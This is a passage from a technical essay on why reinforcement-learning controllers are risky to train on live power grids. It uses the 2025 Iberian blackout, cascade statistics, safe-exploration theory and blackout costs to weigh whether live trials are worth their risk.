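Calculating line flows would not have been enough in Spain, where the problem was voltage.

Alternating current involves *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that a transmission line supplies a roughly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current, so a lightly loaded line raises the voltage. Reactive power is also hard to send over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

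28 April was an ordinary sunny day in Spain, and around noon the country was exporting about 5,000 MW. Power, voltage and frequency began to swing back and forth at 12:03, and again at 12:19. The control of a power converter in southern Spain drove the first oscillation. The second was a known pattern in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe.

The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol for damping the oscillations. They reconnected lines in Spain (ten of them, according to Bialek), reduced exports to France, and switched the direct-current link between the countries to a fixed level of power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association that succeeded UCTE, found that these measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. The voltage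 rose because more lines were now sharing less power, so each absorbed less reactive power. The Spanish operator had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings, and they could only be reconnected manually.

At 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage on the main grid was below 420,000 volts (420 kV), within the Spanish limit of 435 kV, but less than a minute and a half later the Iberian Peninsula had lost power.

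| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
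| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the collapse is complete |

Spanish rules at the time had renewable plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so when their output fell, they absorbed less. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) estimate that the first 500 MW reduction removed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) of absorption. The Granada trip removed another 165 MVAr. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them, removing more absorption. As plants disconnected, the lines also carried less power, which raised the voltage further.

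Operators could see little warning in the voltages on their control-room screens. When the Granada transformer tripped, the transmission line beside it was at 417.9 kV, well inside the limit, but the relay was measuring the voltage on the other side of the transformer. ENTSO-E also found that protection settings at many plants differed from the requirements, and that some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated.

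Load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but more than 50 million people still lost power. Load shedding is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and here the frequency was falling because high voltage was causing generators to disconnect. When customers were cut off, their equipment stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines became even more lightly loaded, which made the overvoltage worse. According to Bialek, the investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid either. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that, in the panel's simulations, more inertia (the energy stored in spinning generators) would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe.

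Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage rise. The complete separation came 27 seconds after the Granada trip. A controller that acts every five minutes might not have made a single decision between the first sign of trouble and the end. A human supervisor watching a learning controller, ready to stop it if something looked wrong, might not have had time to act either.

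This event did not involve a learned controller either. The operators were following a protocol, not experimenting, and the protocol worked as intended. ENTSO-E found no single root cause, so it would be wrong to say that the damping measures caused the blackout. Conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have, the renewable plants could not respond to voltage, the reactors had to be switched manually, and Spain allowed its grid to run very close to the voltage at which plants disconnect. In Portugal, where renewable plants help to control voltage, no plants disconnected in this way until the collapse spread from Spain. With better voltage control, the same measures might have gone unnoticed.

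The case shows that an action can improve the quantity it targets while using up the margin in another. A learner rewarded for damping oscillations would have recorded a success at 12:22, ten minutes before the voltage went out of control. It would then have had to determine which of several actions, if any, contributed to a collapse that also depended on relay settings it could not observe.

A controller learning on the live grid could have discovered this danger only through the blackout itself. From milder events it would have learned the opposite lesson, because reconnecting lines to damp oscillations is standard practice and normally works. Training on historical records would not have helped either, since this was the first blackout of its kind in Europe, and a simulator that calculates one steady state every five minutes would not have produced it. A better simulator is more promising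 than live learning. Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism on a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes, and their method identified the event that set it off.

### How often a disturbance spreads

Two famous disasters are a poor basis for judging the risk of ordinary switching. Bialek mentions that operators often switch lines off at night to keep the voltage down, without customers noticing. The simulated grid in RL2Grid also usually kept running after a topology action. If nearly all switching is harmless, perhaps a learner could do a fair amount of it safely.

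The best evidence on this comes from records of faults. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, analysed 10,942 automatic line outages that one North American utility recorded over 14 years. Outages less than a minute apart formed one generation, and a gap of more than an hour marked the start of a new cascade. This gave 6,687 cascades, most of them with a single generation. The number of generations $G$ closely followed a Zipf distribution,

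$$P(G = k) = \frac{1}{\zeta(s)\,k^{s}}, \qquad s \approx 3,$$

where $\zeta(s)$, the Riemann zeta function, is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

With $s = 3$, about 83 per cent of cascades end after the first generation, which supports the objection. But the chance that a cascade continues rises as it grows, from 17 per cent after the first generation to 38 per cent after the second and 52 per cent after the third. Each lost line leaves the remaining lines with more power to carry. About 0.5 per cent of cascades reach ten generations or more, which for this utility means two or three a year. Dobson counted lost lines, not customers without power, and most of these long cascades are not large blackouts.

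*Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) found that each line outage led on average to 0.28 further outages. At that rate, 100 initial outages lead to about 39 more, including those caused by the further outages. This average effect is modest, but cascading made an event with more than five outages about ten times as likely.

At a 5 per cent exploration rate, a learner would take 5,256 random actions a year. If each were as likely as a line fault in Dobson's data to start a chain of ten or more generations, about 26 of them would do so. That estimate is certainly too high, because many topology actions take nothing out of service and a storm can bring down several lines without one failure causing another. If only one random action in a hundred were as disruptive as an average fault, the learner would start about one long chain every four years. Nobody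 has measured the true ratio for exploratory switching, and it would differ from grid to grid.

In Dobson's data, the share of long chains also rose as conditions worsened, from 0.4 per cent outside peak hours to 1 per cent in peak hours and 3.7 per cent during storms. A rule that keeps a controller idle until the grid is under strain would concentrate its exploratory actions in the times when long chains are more likely.

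Watching only the lines next to the one the controller switches is not enough. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) found that a neighbouring line was the next to fail in only about one sixth of cases, and that the same line failed again in about a quarter.

The size of blackouts matters as much as their frequency. According to Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, the number of customers affected follows a power law,

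$$P(S > x) \approx C x^{-\alpha},$$

so very large blackouts are much more common than a bell curve or an exponential would suggest. They found that the exponent for American blackouts is close to the one for city sizes, for which their simulations used 1.37. With that value, a blackout ten times as large is only about 23 times as rare. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* measured lost power in North America and found an exponent of 1, which makes it just ten times as rare. In that case blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 MW account for as much lost power in the long run as the far more numerous ones of 100 to 1,000 MW.

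With an exponent below 2, the variance of the blackout size is infinite (or, since a real grid is finite, extremely large), so a controller that learns by averaging its results converges slowly on the true average. Halving the typical error takes about thirteen times as many observations when the exponent is 1.37, compared with four times as many for ordinary data. Until a rare large blackout occurs, the controller's average will usually make the action look safer than it is.

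Researchers disagree about why blackouts vary so much in size. One explanation is that grids drift towards a critical state because growing demand uses up whatever margin engineers add. Nesti and colleagues argue that blackout sizes vary because city sizes do, since a grid that breaks apart may cut off a village or a large city. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) describes other models in which a cascade is either very small or takes down a large part of the system, with little in between. It attributes the difference between models to assumptions such as how much overload a line tolerates. If a model with this split is right for a given grid, a learner could see many small failures without any sign that a large one was possible.

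In all of these accounts most disturbances stay small, so the objection is right about the typical action. But it fails for a learner that takes thousands of exploratory actions a year on a transmission grid, because even if only a small share of them cause large disturbances, a serious event may follow within a few years. Exploring only when the grid is lightly loaded reduces the risk. In Nesti and colleagues' simulations of the German grid, when lines were planned to run at up to 70 per cent of their emergency limit, nearly 98 per cent of blackouts involved just one part breaking away. When they were planned to run at up to 90 per cent of it, the share fell to 90 per cent.

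The argument from cascades is also much weaker for distribution grids, because their tree-like feeders usually have no parallel path to overload. Voltage problems are a partial exception, since rooftop solar systems probably helped to start the Iberian collapse by disconnecting in large numbers. A trial on one feeder could not disturb the transmission grid above it, but a policy that made the same mistake on thousands of feeders at once could.

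## Why a grid cannot be reset after a failed trial

When a policy fails in a simulator, the program loads a new starting state and training continues. The reset returns the environment to a chosen state, lets researchers repeat a trial under identical conditions, and ensures that a failure causes no lasting harm. After a live grid collapses, operators can usually restore normal operation, slowly and with some luck, but they cannot repeat the trial under identical conditions or undo the harm.

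To study learning on real hardware, some researchers look for a task that keeps these advantages. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, built a test bed where a learner watches a screen through a camera and plays Atari video games through an emulated keyboard. The delays and noise are real, but losing a game hurts nobody. They wanted to avoid dangers such as a learner operating several grid breakers in quick succession without allowing for their real delays, and causing a short circuit, a fire or a system-wide shutdown.

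### Restarting a grid after a collapse

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems have to run before the generator does. Restoration therefore begins with black-start units, which can start without outside power. Many of them are hydroelectric plants, where a battery or a small diesel engine is enough to let water into the turbine.

Operators then use the unit to energise a line to a nearby substation. Because an empty line pushes the voltage up, they proceed in short sections. Next they connect customers in small blocks. Each block slows the generators down, at an initial rate of

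$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E},$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ the size of the block and $E$ the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose a single unit stores 800 megajoules. If operators connect 100 MW at once, the frequency falls by about 3 Hz per second and passes the 2 Hz deviation that can collapse a grid in under a second, before the governor can respond. A block of 5 MW gives the governor about 13 seconds. Operators also have to guess the size of each block, because after hours without power the fridges and heaters all start together and draw more than usual.

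The result is an island, a small grid running on its own. As it grows, operators add larger power stations and more customers. To join two islands, operators have to match their frequency, voltage and phase (the point each has reached in its voltage cycle) before closing the breaker between them. A bad match sends a surge through the generators and can black out both islands.

If a neighbouring grid is still running, operators can also import power from it. Spain used both methods on 28 April 2025. The Spanish transmission operator Red Eléctrica (2025), ENTSO-E (2025) and the trade publication Power Peak Digest give the times of the main events after the collapse at 12:33.

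| Time | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:43 | The first Spanish substation, Hernani, receives power from France | Red Eléctrica |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain | Power Peak Digest |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants start | ENTSO-E |
| 18:36 | The first line between Spain and Portugal is live again | ENTSO-E |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete | ENTSO-E |
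| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete | ENTSO-E |
| 07:00 | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand has supply | Red Eléctrica |

Restoration was less smooth than the table suggests. Both Portuguese plants had failed in earlier attempts. In Spain, according to Power Magazine, black starts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, and operators had to re-energise them from neighbouring zones. Some units would not start, telephone links to distribution companies and power stations failed, and renewable plants that nobody could control destabilised the islands.

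The *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) by CSN, Spain's nuclear regulator, adds that operators often had to repeat the same manoeuvre because their procedures assumed a local outage with a working grid around it. The Trillo nuclear plant regained one of its power supplies at 14:03, but lost it four times before the supply became stable at 20:28.

Restoration times vary widely. In 2006, when much of the continental grid stayed energized in three separate areas, operators reconnected them within 38 minutes. After the 2003 blackout, some parts of the United States waited four days. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the last customers in Iberia waited around 17 hours.

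A learner would need many such restorations. The DQN agent in RL2Grid collects 20,000 steps before it starts learning, and a random policy on the 36-substation test grid lasted 42.6 steps on average. At that rate, the learner would fail about 470 times before its first update. Most of those failures would be local outages, not national blackouts, but even if each restoration took only an hour, together they would take nearly three weeks.

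### What restoration does not bring back

By the time a grid is restored after a failed trial, demand and weather have changed, and some equipment may be out of service. Operators also change the system after a serious failure. The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout recommended automatic control of shunt reactors and a different control mode for renewable plants, and each of these would change the effect of a given action. Part of the learning controller's earlier experience would then no longer apply.

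It is also hard to measure an action's effect without identical conditions. A simulator can run the same day with and without the action, and the difference is the action's effect on that day. Each day on a live grid happens only once, so the learner has to compare different days. Suppose an action saves €2,000 a day on average, while the daily cost of running the grid varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of €20,000. To detect the saving at two standard errors, the learner would need about 800 days with the action and 800 without, or more than four years in total. Engineers can measure the immediate change in line flows much faster, but reinforcement learning is supposed to account for the later consequences, which take this long to measure.

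A failed trial can also cause harm that remains after power is restored. A person can die when their breathing machine stops, and a furnace can be damaged when the metal inside it sets. Overheating permanently weakens transformer insulation and the metal in power lines, so even an overload that trips nothing can shorten the equipment's life.

A blackout also forces other safety systems into real use. In the 2025 blackout, all seven Spanish reactors lost outside power and relied on diesel generators for 5 to 15 hours. One generator at Trillo failed to start and another took over, and CSN concluded that nuclear safety was never compromised. But a learning controller that caused repeated blackouts would repeatedly force the country to rely on all its backup systems without planning for it.

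### Ergodicity, or why learning theory assumes a way back

Learning theory usually models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. An MDP is ergodic (some authors say "communicating") if every state can be reached from every other state under some policy, so a controller can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most guarantees for exploration rely on this assumption, and that most physical systems violate it because they would break before they had been adequately explored.

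A grid with two states, *running* and *collapsed*, is enough to show what goes wrong. The controller has two actions. Holding keeps the grid running and earns 0.5 points per step. Switching has an unknown effect:

- In world A, switching collapses the grid. *Collapsed* is an absorbing state, meaning that no action leads out of it, and the reward there is 0 forever.
- In world B, switching leaves the grid running and earns 1 point per step.

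Until the controller switches for the first time, the two worlds look exactly alike. Say it first switches at step $\tau$ out of $T$. In world A it should have held, and it loses half a point at step $\tau$ and at every step afterwards. In world B it should have switched from the start, and it has lost half a point at every step before $\tau$. Even if it acts perfectly from then on, the two losses add up to

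$$\tfrac{1}{2}(T-\tau+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tau-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}T.$$

The sum is the same for every $\tau$, including $\tau = T+1$, which represents a controller that never switches. So in at least one of the worlds the controller loses at least a quarter of a point per step on average, however long it runs, even if it chooses $\tau$ at random.

If the grid comes back 192 steps (16 hours) after a collapse, the controller can switch once, lose about 97 points at worst, and act correctly from then on. Over a million steps, that is a loss of 0.0001 per step. Guarantees for trial and error generally assume that a mistake causes a limited loss, which enough later experience makes up for. The guarantee that Q-learning finds the best policy also requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible in world A because the learner can try switching only once.

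Spain's grid was restored, so a blackout is not an absorbing state for the wires and power stations. It can still be modeled as one for a topology controller, because operators restored the grid with tools that no such controller has. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in robotics, where a robot arm that has pushed an object off the table cannot go on learning until a person puts the object back. Restoring the grid also does not undo deaths or the destruction of equipment. And operators would presumably disconnect a controller that had just blacked out their country, which would end its learning.

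### Exploring only where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel wanted a learner to explore without giving up its way back. They start from a home state $s_0$ and let the learner follow an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until somebody recalls it at an unpredictable time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. The policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\Pr(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta.$$

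Here $\beta$ is the learner's belief about how the environment works, expressed as probabilities over possible MDPs. The learner's probability of getting home, averaged over those MDPs and weighted by $\beta$, must be at least $\delta$.

The same return policy has to work for all the possibilities. A trip is not safe if only one of two routes leads home and the learner does not know which. Safety is also a property of whole policies, not of single states or actions, because risk accumulates. An action with a 1 per cent chance of no return meets a safety level of 0.95 if the learner takes it five times, but not six. The learner from earlier sections takes 5,256 random actions a year. Its average risk of no return would have to be below one in 100,000 per action to keep a 95 per cent chance of getting home at the end of the year.

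Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check, which also rules out some safe exploration. Their method worked on simulated terrain, including a map of Mars. It assumes that the belief $\beta$ is sound and links different states, so that the learner can find out about an action before taking it. On a grid, that knowledge would have to come from a power-flow model.

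The definition has a gap when applied to a grid because it requires only that the learner be able to return to its starting state, whatever harm occurs on the way. If the return policy could include a black start, a national blackout with a reliable restoration plan would count as safe. To fix this, designers would have to include the harm in the state description, so that a running grid after a fatal blackout is a different state from a running grid before it.

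### Agents that have to try everything

The theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, applies to a grid only to the extent that the grid meets its assumptions.

The agent must be asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer could simulate. The true environment must also satisfy a "No Heaven" assumption, which says that no course of action brings rewards that approach the maximum forever. Suppose such an agent has tried something $n$ times and never tries it again. Some computable environment matches all its experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after trial $n+1$. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop at $n$. It therefore tries everything infinitely often. If destruction stays within reach, each of infinitely many attempts carries at least some fixed probability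 $\varepsilon$ of it, so the chance of surviving $k$ of them is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. The agent can avoid this only if destruction moves out of reach. For a capable agent, that would mean a great loss of power to act, which is why the paper's title includes "or incapacitated".

An agent that weighs probabilities can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action worth 0.5 and a risky one that might be worth more. At the beginning, trying the risky action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt would lower it to less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying.

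### Asking for help

Doing about as well as a trusted mentor is a more modest aim than asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that never explores by itself. It hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and it does this less often over time. It matches the mentor in the long run if its prior beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The design is idealised because the agent has to weigh every computable environment.

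Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without such beliefs. If $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given none before, then the probability of avoiding it altogether is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

They first show that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a rate that never fades, or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They then show that an agent can avoid both outcomes under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one state must be nearly as safe in similar states, which they call local generalization. The agent then acts alone in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. As the time horizon grows, its extra risk compared with the mentor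 and its rate of questions both go to zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with absorbing states and no resets. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to train a controller on a live grid with a human operator as the mentor, but they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

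The upper bound on the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions and $n$ is the number of quantities that describe a state. A million decisions, made every five minutes, would take about nine and a half years. Ignoring constants, the agent would ask about up to 10 per cent of them if two quantities described a state, and up to about 93 per cent if a hundred did, which is few for a grid. A practical method might need far fewer questions, especially if it started from recorded data.

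Local generalization is a more serious problem, because protection relays have sharp thresholds. In the 2006 disturbance, the relay at Wehrendorf tripped at 2,100 amperes. A coupling that added 67 amperes would have tripped the line if it was already carrying 2,050, but not if it was carrying 2,000. Plaut and colleagues would answer that a good description of the state sets these cases far apart, for example by including the distance to the relay's limit. But E.ON Netz's dispatchers said they did not know that limit. A controller trained on the information they had would have treated the two cases as nearly the same and would not have asked for help.

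The people who closed the coupler that evening were also the mentor the agent would have asked, and the guarantee compares the agent with its mentor.

### Reversing an action and reversing its consequences

Many grid actions look easy to undo. An operator can reclose a breaker within seconds and restore a voltage set-point with one command, so a learning controller could perhaps try an action, observe the result, and reverse the action if the result is bad.

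Reversing a failed action works only if it can be done before the damage occurs. At Landesbergen the line tripped two seconds after the coupler closed. Reopening the coupler would have reversed the action but not restored the line, whose power had already shifted to other lines and was overloading them. An automatic device could react sooner than a controller on a five-minute cycle, but its designers would have to know in advance which reading should trigger it.

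Sometimes the action itself is hard to reverse. When a line opens, the grids at its two ends can drift apart in phase until it is no longer safe to close the breaker. ENTSO-E found that only about 58 per cent of shunt reactor capacity in Spain was connected at 12:32, and operators could not switch the rest back in by hand before the grid collapsed.

The objection is right about much of ordinary control. If a line opens while the grid is lightly loaded and its neighbours have plenty of room, reclosing it five minutes later restores the earlier flows, unless another fault happens in between. A small change to a voltage set-point on a distribution feeder is even safer. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter by staying low enough that the helicopter will land safely if the engine stops. A controller could learn in a similar way from small changes with slow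 effects, if someone had first used a model of the grid to identify those changes.

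## What a failed trial costs and who is liable

Some trials on a live grid are worth their risk, but identifying them requires estimating how likely a failure is, what it would cost and what could be learned from the trial. The cost is the easiest to estimate, yet published figures for it differ by a factor of ten.

### The value of lost load

The value of lost load (VOLL) is the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they wanted but did not get. It is far higher than the price of electricity, because a factory without power loses a shift's production and a household may lose a freezer of food. Nobody sells reliability separately, so economists have no market price for it and mostly rely on surveys. They ask households what they would pay to avoid an outage of a given length, and businesses what the outage would cost them. They divide the answers by the energy those customers would have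 used during the outage.

Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) estimated this value for ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. The state's utility commission adopted the results, according to Brattle's *Estimating the Value of Electricity Reliability*.

| Customers | 1-hour outage ($/MWh) | 8-hour outage ($/MWh) | 16-hour outage ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 3,964 | 1,407 | 1,091 |
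| Small businesses | 666,907 | 195,591 | 239,280 |
| Larger businesses | 22,721 | 6,507 | 9,463 |
| All customers | 35,685 | 10,435 | 13,581 |

The cost per megawatt-hour is so high for small businesses because they use little electricity, so even a moderate loss is large for each megawatt-hour. Across all customers, the average cost per megawatt-hour is lower for an eight-hour outage than for a one-hour outage, but the total cost is higher. An outage of 1,000 MW costs about $36 million if it lasts one hour and $83 million if it lasts eight.

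In Great Britain, a study by the consultancy NERA for the network companies' association valued unsupplied electricity at £23,271 per MWh. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Values of customer reliability* (2024) gives A$41,480 per MWh for households in the country's main electricity market. The regulator raised its values by 3.81 per cent in December 2025 to match inflation (*Values of Customer Reliability 2025 Annual Adjustment*, 2025).

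These numbers are less precise than they look. *Variation in the VOLL in Member States*, from the EU energy regulators' agency ACER, lists national values from €7,000 per MWh in Greece to €69,000 in the Netherlands. The choice of survey method alone can change the result fivefold, according to a study that ACER (2024) commissioned. In Australia, the value for very large industrial customers fell from A$142 per kilowatt-hour in 2019 to A$12 in 2024, adjusted for inflation. The regulator used much the same method both times but had a different mix of companies in its sample.

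VOLL also measures the cost of ordinary outages better than that of national ones. The Australian values cover interruptions of up to 12 hours, and about 95 per cent of interruptions there begin in the local distribution network. A household that imagines a few hours without light probably assumes the trains, telephones and shops still work.

### What large blackouts have cost

*Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout* (Corwin and Miles, 1978) uses figures from city agencies, insurers and companies to estimate losses of more than $350 million in the money of the time, and calls this a lower bound. Only about $56 million came directly from the loss of electricity. The rest came from how people and organisations responded. Looting and arson made up almost half of the total, which no engineer could have predicted from the number of megawatts lost.

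Estimates for the North American blackout of August 2003 are higher, partly because it affected far more people. *The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004), by ELCON, an association of large electricity users, reports ICF Consulting's estimate of $7 billion to $10 billion. ICF multiplied the energy that customers lost by a value per unit of energy from earlier studies. The Anderson Economic Group added up lost income, spoiled goods, and costs to utilities and government, and got $4.5 billion to $8.2 billion. The US Department of Energy estimated about $6 billion.

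Estimates of the cost of Spain's April 2025 blackout are surprisingly low. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* put it at less than €400 million, based on the bank's own records of card payments and cash withdrawals and assuming that investment, exports and public spending did not change. Household spending fell by 34 per cent on the day, but people made up over half of that loss in the next two days. The Spanish government gave €800 million as a preliminary upper limit, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). The main business lobby estimated €1.6 billion. It also warned that oil refineries might need a week or more to resume full operation and that some industrial ovens had been damaged, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

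VOLL gives a much larger estimate. If Spain went without 25,000 MW for an average of eight hours, the cost at ACER's Spanish value of €23,000 per MWh would be €4.6 billion, nearly three times the lobby's estimate and more than eleven times the bank's. VOLL should include losses that national income does not, such as the time of a person who spends four hours in a stopped lift and buys the groceries on Tuesday instead. None of these methods assigns a monetary value to deaths.

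Damaged equipment adds to the cost. A large power transformer costs several million dollars, much less than a blackout. But manufacturers build most transformers to order, and in recent years buyers have typically waited two to four years for one. Until the replacement arrives, the grid has less margin, and operators may have to pay for extra redispatch.

### When a trial is worth its risk

A trial is worth making if

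$$G > pC,$$

where $G$ is the expected gain from what the controller learns, $p$ is the probability that the trial causes a failure, and $C$ is the cost of that failure. The gain counts only if the lesson changes what the controller does later. If a trial has one chance in a hundred of revealing a switching measure that would save $500,000 over its lifetime, $G$ is $5,000.

If each random action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $5 billion blackout, $pC$ is also $5,000, so this trial would only just break even. The learner from earlier sections takes 5,256 random actions a year, so at this risk its expected blackout cost would be about $26 million a year.

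That sum is small next to what operators spend on congestion. Germany's network regulator has put the cost of congestion management, including redispatch, at around €3 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. A controller that saved 1 per cent of that would save €30 million a year, so with these inputs the test does not clearly rule out exploration on a live grid.

The relevant gain from live exploration is only what it adds to a controller that engineers have already trained in a simulator. Suppose the simulator-trained controller saves 5 per cent of the German bill, or €150 million a year, and a year of live exploration increases that saving by a tenth. The extra €15 million a year would cover the risk several times over if the improvement lasted ten years, but not if it lasted only one. Ten years is optimistic because the grid changes.

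Everything else in this comparison matters less than $p$:

| Chance of a $5 billion blackout per random action | Expected cost per action | Expected cost per year | Average wait for a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $50 | $0.26 million | 19,000 years |
| 1 in a million | $5,000 | $26 million | 190 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $263 million | 19 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | $2.6 billion | 1.9 years |

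Exploration is good value if $p$ is one in 100 million, but at one in 10,000 its expected cost is close to Germany's whole congestion bill. Nobody knows beforehand which row applies. Dobson's outage records suggested that, if a random action were a hundredth as disruptive as an average fault, a learner would start a long chain of line outages about every four years. If one such chain in a hundred grew into a $5 billion blackout, $p$ would be roughly one in two million. The hundredth and the one in a hundred are both guesses, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

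A first year without a blackout would not show that the learner is safe either. Even at one in 10,000, it has a 59 per cent chance of getting through that year without one.

The illustration also leaves out smaller failures. Suppose that costs down to $5 million follow the power law with an exponent of 1, which fits some records of North American blackouts, and that the chance of a loss above $5 billion is still one in a million. Blackouts costing between $5 million and $5 billion would then add about $34,500 to the expected cost of each action, nearly seven times the original $5,000. Each action would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss of at least $5 million, or about five such losses a year.

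Finally, the test treats losing $5 billion once every 190 years as equivalent to paying $26 million every year, though most governments would surely prefer the annual payment.

The expected cost is much lower for small voltage changes on a distribution feeder. Suppose engineers have calculated that a trial could, at worst, cut power to 5 MW of household demand for an hour. At the Texas value for households, that outage would cost about $20,000. Even if one trial in 10,000 ended that way, the expected cost would be $2 per trial, or a little over $10,000 a year for 5,256 trials.

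The possible saving on one feeder is small too. A slightly lower voltage makes some appliances use less energy. If the feeder delivers 20,000 MWh a year at $50 per MWh, a 1 per cent reduction saves $10,000 a year, which roughly offsets the risk. The trial is attractive because the lesson can be reused. If a thousand similar feeders could adopt the improved policy, the saving would be $10 million a year, but only one neighbourhood would have borne the risk of learning it.

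### Penalties after the 2011 Southwest blackout

The expected-value test adds up everyone's gains and losses. A grid operator deciding whether to allow a trial will also ask which losses it would have to bear.

In the United States, a company that breaches a reliability standard could face a civil penalty of up to $1,584,648 per violation per day as of August 2026, according to *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A violation that lasted a year could in theory cost about $578 million, but actual penalties have been much lower.

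On 8 September 2011, a 500,000-volt line belonging to Arizona Public Service tripped. The cascade that followed cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico, some until the next day, with more than 30,000 MWh of energy lost. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which enforces the standards, gave both figures in an order on one of the companies involved (FERC, 2014).

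The investigation ended in six settlements. The largest penalty described in FERC's final announcement (2015) was $16 million, paid by the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which was responsible at the time for monitoring the whole western grid. Four other organizations agreed to pay more than $21 million in total, including $6 million from California's grid operator (Utility Dive) and $650,000 from Southern California Edison (Energy Policy Update, 2014). The remaining settlement required the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency, to improve its operations.

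The penalties came to more than $37 million, but only a little over $10 million was cash. The companies could spend the rest on improvements to the grid beyond what the standards required. At the Texas value for an eight-hour outage, 30,000 MWh is worth about $313 million, so the penalties amounted to roughly an eighth of the harm. In 2009, Florida Power and Light had agreed to a $25 million penalty, larger than any of these, according to the National Law Review.

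Investigators found that WECC had failed to identify and prevent breaches of operating limits, had used an inadequate method for setting those limits, and was unaware of how certain automatic protection schemes would affect the grid. WECC neither admitted nor denied the violations. In effect, the commission penalised WECC for not knowing how its grid would respond to a disturbance. A learning controller explores because the grid's response to its actions is uncertain, so a company that allowed it to explore would have trouble using ignorance of that response as an excuse.

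### What a utility owes its customers

Utilities have considerable protection against claims from customers. In New York, Consolidated Edison's terms of service excluded liability for interruptions caused by its ordinary negligence. The state's utility regulator had approved these terms, and a court upheld them in *Lo Vico v. Consolidated Edison Co* (1979), rejecting claims for food that spoiled during the 1977 blackout.

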